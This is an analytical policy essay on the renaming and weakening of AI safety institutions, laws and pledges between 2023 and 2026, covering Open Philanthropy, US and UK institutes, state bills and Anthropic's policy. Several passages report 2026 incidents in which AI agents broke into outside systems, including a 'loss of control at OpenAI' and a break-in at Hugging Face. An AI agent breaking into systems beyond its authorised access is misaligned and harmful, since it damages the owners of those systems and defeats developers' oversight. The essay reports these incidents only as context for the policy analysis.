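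Open Philanthropy spent most of its first decade advising one foundation, Good Ventures, on how to give away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put its total giving at more than $4 billion, for causes that included global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and much of the early money for AI safety came from people connected with it.

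Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly because it now worked with many donors but outsiders still thought of it as Good Ventures' staff. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gave two examples of funds with outside donors: one against lead poisoning, with over $125 million from about a dozen partners, and one for economic growth, with over $120 million. The Chronicle also reported that other donors had given more than $300 million on the organisation's advice, mostly to global health.

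Open Philanthropy also had smaller reasons for the change. People confused it with better-known organisations, which it did not identify. "Open" had partly referred to its unusual habit of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with experts, which stopped as it grew. The new name combines "co", for cooperation, with "efficient", for its interest in getting the most from each dollar.

The timing makes it unlikely that the new name was a response to Leading the Future. In summer 2024, a new communications director began looking at how the organisation presented itself. Its leaders discussed a new name in February 2025, six months before the election fund launched. They had not committed to a change, and agreed to keep the old name if they found nothing better.

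The organisation also turned its programmes into funds that outside donors could join. One team had supported people and groups concerned with AI and other global risks. The organisation split that team's work between a fund called Navigating Transformative AI and another for global catastrophic risks, but the team's members and work stayed the same. Good Ventures planned to increase its giving, and the organisation expected to continue all the work the foundation had been funding.

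These plans suggest that the new name did not bring a retreat from AI safety. Because they do not record actual grants, they cannot show whether spending on AI rose or fell in 2026. The funder promised more to another of its causes, global health and development, setting aside $175 million for projects recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Open Philanthropy may also have changed its name to distance itself from attacks on effective altruism. Opponents of AI regulation had often blamed the movement for spreading alarm, and the funder was closely associated with it. No direct evidence supports this explanation. Coefficient Giving did not mention effective altruism in its account of the renaming, but this proves little, because an organisation trying to escape a controversy would be unlikely to say so. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog with no reason to protect the funder, said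 the change was meant to distinguish the funder's new grantmaking from the original coalition.

Open Philanthropy is also unlikely to have changed its name to obscure its connection to effective altruism, since the old name contained neither "effective altruism" nor "AI safety". The change might have made old criticism slightly harder to find, but it removed no word that opponents objected to. The organisation still chose causes that are important, neglected and tractable, a method closely associated with effective altruists, and its new fund for catastrophic risks would openly support effective altruist work in that area.

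## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Between 2023 and 2026, legislators and companies abandoned most of the rules that could have stopped the release of a dangerous model. Congress never enacted licensing, California and New York gave up their bans on unreasonably risky releases, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the most demanding promise in its policy. Rules on testing and disclosure survived, and audit requirements reappeared in Illinois. Name changes were a poor guide to these losses, since Open Philanthropy continued its work under a new name and Anthropic did not rename its policy after dropping the pledge.

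The last column of the table gives the confidence in the cause, not in the facts of the change.

| Case | Name | Remit | Powers or resources | Who decided | Best-supported cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing in Washington | None to change | Proposals moved from permission towards tests and reports | No existing power lost | Congress, by not acting | Weak support and no agreed test of danger | Low |
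| California | New bill | Same catastrophic harms, fewer developers | Ban, shutdown rule and audits dropped; disclosure duties enacted | Newsom, then Wiener and other legislators | The veto, then industry objections | High for the 2025 cuts, moderate for the veto |
| New York | Same act | Fewer kinds of incident | Ban and larger fines dropped; new state office | Hochul, after bargaining with Bores | Industry lobbying | Moderate |
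| Summits | "Safety" dropped | Severe risks left out from Paris onwards | No powers to lose | Host governments | Hosts' economic aims | High for Paris, low for Delhi |
| Network of institutes | "Safety" dropped | Little change | All members stayed | Its members | Keeping the United States in, or matching members' new names | Low |
| UK institute | "Safety" became "Security" | Bias dropped, some crimes added | Budget grew; promised legal right to test shelved | Kyle for the name, ministers for the bill | Relations with Washington and economic growth | Moderate for the bill, low for the name |
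| US institute | "Safety" dropped | Foreign models and opposition to foreign rules added | Flat budget; later stopped most public reports on models | Lutnick, under Trump | Change of government | High |
| Anthropic's policy | Unchanged | Still concerns catastrophe | Pledge to pause dropped; risk reports added | Anthropic | Competition | Moderate |
| Open Philanthropy | New name | Little change | More outside donors | Its leaders | Attracting those donors | High |

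A comparison of so few cases can reveal patterns but cannot establish what caused them. The British and American institutes both lacked a statute to protect them and answered to ministers who wanted a change, so comparing them cannot show how much a statute would have helped. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asked the same six questions about six arrangements for governing AI and gave a similar warning about his results. The most capable AI systems in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he could not tell which of the two explained the problems he found.

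### Who made the changes

Lutnick's renaming is the clearest case of an imposed change. Newsom's veto and Hochul's threat of a veto also left Wiener and Bores with little choice over their state bills, although both then bargained over what to keep.

Trump required the whole executive branch to use the term "super intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), he also told his science adviser to propose a legal definition of it. If Congress adopted a definition broader or narrower than the current one for artificial intelligence, existing laws could cover different products, and what began as relabelling could become a change of remit.

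Sponsors chose the changes in Britain, at the summits and in the final version of California's bill. Wiener made his concessions to get Newsom's signature, and he got it. It is less clear what Kyle hoped to gain by renaming Britain's institute. He may have wanted goodwill in Washington, but no published evidence shows that anyone there had asked for the new name or rewarded Britain for it.

Anthropic and Open Philanthropy chose their own changes, and seem to have done so more because of competition and fundraising than because of opponents of regulation. This counts against the idea that fear of those opponents explains most of the changes. Public institutes may still have acted out of such fear, because a small government office risks more by annoying those opponents than a company with its own revenue does.

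In several cases the name changed but the work continued, whoever made the decision. Examples include the network of institutes, Open Philanthropy, and the American centre's second renaming, in 2026. Britain's institute also largely continued its work, except on bias.

The evidence that organised opponents and industry lobbyists had influence is clearer for legislation than for institutions' names. California's committee staff listed the cuts that legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, and reporters traced New York's cuts to lobbying. This difference may partly reflect the available records. Legislatures publish their drafts, but ministries rarely publish their arguments about a name, so equally heavy lobbying over names could have gone unnoticed.

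Similar changes could also happen in many places without a common campaign. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient", three separate pressures that push governments and companies towards lighter checks. Developers want to release models quickly, governments want national industries to compete, and testing how a model behaves is easier than establishing what is happening inside it. They do not claim to have proved that these pressures caused the changes. But their account fits the table better than a single cause does, since an economic motive recurs in Paris, in Sacramento and at Anthropic among people who had little else in common.

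### A worked estimate for the UK renaming

Bayes' rule is useful in the British case because the evidence is mixed. Suppose there are only two explanations: Kyle renamed the institute mainly to accommodate Washington, or he wanted to describe its existing work more clearly. With even prior odds, each starts at 50%.

The likelihoods below are invented to illustrate the method. Nobody has measured them.

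- **Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech, which had not been among the institute's test areas.** Suppose there was a 30% chance of this if he was accommodating Washington, and a 10% chance if he was only clarifying. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3.
- **Ministers delayed the AI bill, and Labour sources blamed Trump's election.** Suppose the chances were 60% under accommodation and 30% under clarification. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2.
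- **The institute kept studying loss of control during 2025.** This is quite likely under accommodation, because a sponsor might change the name to protect the work, but it is more likely still under clarification. With chances of 60% and 90%, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or two-thirds.

If the three clues are independent, the calculation is:

posterior odds = 1 × 3 × 2 × 2/3 = 4

Odds of four to one give accommodation a probability of 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

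The answer depends on how much weight the remark about free speech gets, and Britain's own disputes over free speech might also explain that remark. If the chance of such a remark under clarification rises from 10% to 30%, the first ratio falls from 3 to 1. The posterior odds are then 1 × 1 × 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33, and the probability of accommodation falls to 57%.

The clues may not be independent either, since a wish for good relations with Trump could explain both the remark and the delay to the bill. If we keep the original figure for the remark and leave out the bill, the odds are 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

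A bigger problem is that the comparison omits a third explanation. Kyle may have renamed the institute for domestic reasons, such as the campaign against AI-generated child abuse images. Suppose this explanation starts out as likely as each of the other two and predicts all three clues as well as accommodation does. With the original numbers, accommodation and domestic politics would each have a probability of about 44%, and clarification about 11%. The clues would then make pure clarification unlikely, but we couldn't tell from them whether Kyle was thinking of Washington or of British voters.

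### Opponents and events in 2026

Opponents of regulation kept their influence in Washington throughout 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the September accord, the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Yet federal testing grew, Illinois made audits compulsory and Britain gave its institute more money. If pressure from opponents were the main influence on safety institutions, we would expect those institutions to have retreated more that year.

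The incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems explain only part of this growth, because some of it happened earlier. The American centre announced its latest testing agreements on 5 May (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The Illinois vote on audits and Trump's order on testing also came before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

By June, models had become better at hacking. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the June order as seemingly a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that models such as Anthropic's Mythos had thrown the administration's hands-off policy into disarray. The administration responded to these capabilities before the public learned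 what agents had already done.

The July break-in strengthened arguments that some politicians were already making. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to give the American centre a legal basis, told a House hearing that "the loss of control at OpenAI" showed how urgent the centre's work was. He thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year, five times what his bill offered. But he had already proposed that figure in June and withdrawn it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

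At the same hearing Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI in Delhi five months earlier, agreed that the centre could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His answer shows that an official can oppose regulation and still want the government to test models. But this agreement did not produce money. The centre's budget had been flat for three fiscal years, and Congress was funding agencies at largely the same levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

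Britain did provide money, with HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announcing an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the funding in the context of the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put governments under pressure to act. Another influence was the industry body techUK, which had asked for more funding for the institute in its own submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

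A smaller item in the Budget is better evidence that the incidents mattered. The government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A government might increase a testing budget for many reasons, but it is unlikely to create a unit for rogue agents unless it has seen some or expects to.

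Opponents in Washington did more to shape the new measures than to prevent them. Trump's testing scheme and his accord were both voluntary. The reported charter of his Super Intelligence Force reflects pressure for and against regulation, since the group will consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, but also the costs of excessive regulation. David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, is an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

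The growth of testing did not help every tester. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out Trump's order. White House officials had also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements. These instructions seem to have come from a dispute over who would control testing. Cairncross wanted a larger role for security officials, while OpenAI defended the centre. Sacks worried instead that an overzealous process could slow the release of models, whoever ran it. The centre's greatest loss of 2026 therefore probably did not come from people who wanted less testing.

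### Why 2026 does not settle the causes of 2025

Events in 2026 may have outweighed pressure that had been decisive a year earlier. When Kyle and Lutnick renamed their institutes, no advanced model was known to have broken into a company during a test, so a minister who wanted to resist opponents of regulation had less evidence to cite. Governments later expanded testing despite opposition, but this does not show that opposition had been unimportant before.

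The decisions about budgets and names were also of different kinds. Neither institute restored "safety" to its name, and a government can increase a budget in response to an attack without regretting a name it chose for other reasons.

Later growth is even compatible with successful accommodation. If Kyle changed the name to keep the institute out of trouble until politicians took the risks more seriously, we would expect its staff to carry on working quietly and to receive more money after an alarming event, which is roughly what happened. But we would expect much the same if he had renamed it for domestic reasons. The events of 2026 are much better evidence about what makes governments fund testing than about why two ministers chose new names.

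### The European Union moved in both directions

In 2026 the European Union's Omnibus, a law that amends earlier digital rules, postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. But in August of that year the European Commission gained powers to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that the national institutes test.

Article 55 of the act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. None of the national institutes can order a withdrawal.

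Seth and Sankarapu judged that outsiders could partly verify compliance with Article 55 if they had properly organised access to models, but that verifying claims under California's SB 53 would require access that independent testers do not ordinarily get. The Commission's new powers will still have little effect unless it is willing to use them against American companies, whose government opposes foreign rules.

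The EU's delay to its rules on recruitment software fits a general wish to reduce the costs of regulation better than it fits a retreat under pressure from AI developers. Those developers had more reason to resist the rules on general-purpose models, which apply to them directly, than the delayed rules, which also burden employers and smaller suppliers. The new enforcement powers took effect on a date that EU legislators had fixed in 2024, so they were not a response to the break-ins of 2026. Somebody would have had to act to postpone them, so they were less likely to be lost through neglect than the bill that British ministers kept promising.

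The EU delayed rules that deal with discrimination, among other harms, and Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, but both kept their attention on the most powerful models. In both places, people who worry mainly about catastrophe lost less than people who worry mainly about unfair decisions.

### Did the word "security" protect the work?

The argument for using security language is that the main work continued. Britain's institute kept studying loss of control, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* named that risk in October 2026. It said ministers would consider how companies might report near misses as well as serious incidents. In the United States, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre was still testing models as it had under Biden. Its staff still included a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano,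 who had led alignment work at OpenAI.

Officials who distrust talk of distant catastrophe may still accept that a government should know whether a model can attack a hospital. Calling the work "security" makes it easier for them to support the testers without first settling the argument about human extinction. HM Treasury listed the institute's new funding under "AI Security", next to funds for cyber defence and protection against biological threats, where it was unlikely to look like support for one side of that argument.

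However, the new name may not be why the work survived. Britain's new money came after alarming incidents and a change of prime minister, and the institute might have received as much under its old name. The British institute had several times the American centre's funding and, according to Transformer, more than three times its staff. Since both had dropped "safety" from their names, political support and money mattered more than the label.

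Security language may even have weakened the American centre. Once officials describe dangerous AI capabilities as a matter of national security, intelligence and defence agencies have a strong claim to test for them. Trump gave the NSA the lead in his June scheme, and a White House memorandum that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre. As a civilian agency, the centre had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told Hindustan Times that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. An institute that adopts security language can therefore lose its independence or its audience even if it continues to work on the same risks.

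Critics of the change also argue that it leaves out harms that involve no attacker. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that is well protected against data theft but unsafe because of its biases. Such a system may treat some patients worse than others, but a security institute that took its name literally would have no reason to examine it.

If the new name limited the institute to subjects that involve an attacker, it would also exclude loss of control, which Britain kept. The government therefore chose which subjects without an attacker were serious enough for the institute, and the name did not require it to drop bias. The American consortium's group on bias also suggests that there was room for choice.

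Divisions between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, the field that studies bias and other present harms, may have made bias easier to drop. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. In its network of researchers who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups.

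Some people in AI ethics believe that attention to human extinction diverts money from harms that are already happening. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" are too vague to turn into a test. An institute that worked on both subjects could have brought the camps together by giving them access to the same models. But the camps shared few projects, so staff working on catastrophic risks had less to lose when ministers removed bias from the list. This effect is only plausible, because Roytburg and Miller studied research papers, not ministers' decisions.

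The charge that security language tied the institutes to national rivalry is stronger in the United States than in Britain, because Lutnick made rivalry part of the centre's official purpose and Kyle gave the British institute no comparable instruction.

British testers depend on the United States, which treats advanced models as national assets. The White House had reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers, and the Cabinet Office said that the tests it announced in October followed work with the developers and the US government. An ally that sees models mainly as a strategic advantage has more reason to withhold them than one that sees testing as a shared safety problem, largely regardless of what the British institute is called.

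In November 2026 a House of Commons committee proposed putting the division of responsibilities into law. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept. The committee also criticised the lack of legal definitions of unacceptable harm. If Parliament supplied those definitions, it would have to decide openly whether they included discrimination, and a minister could no longer decide this through a press release.
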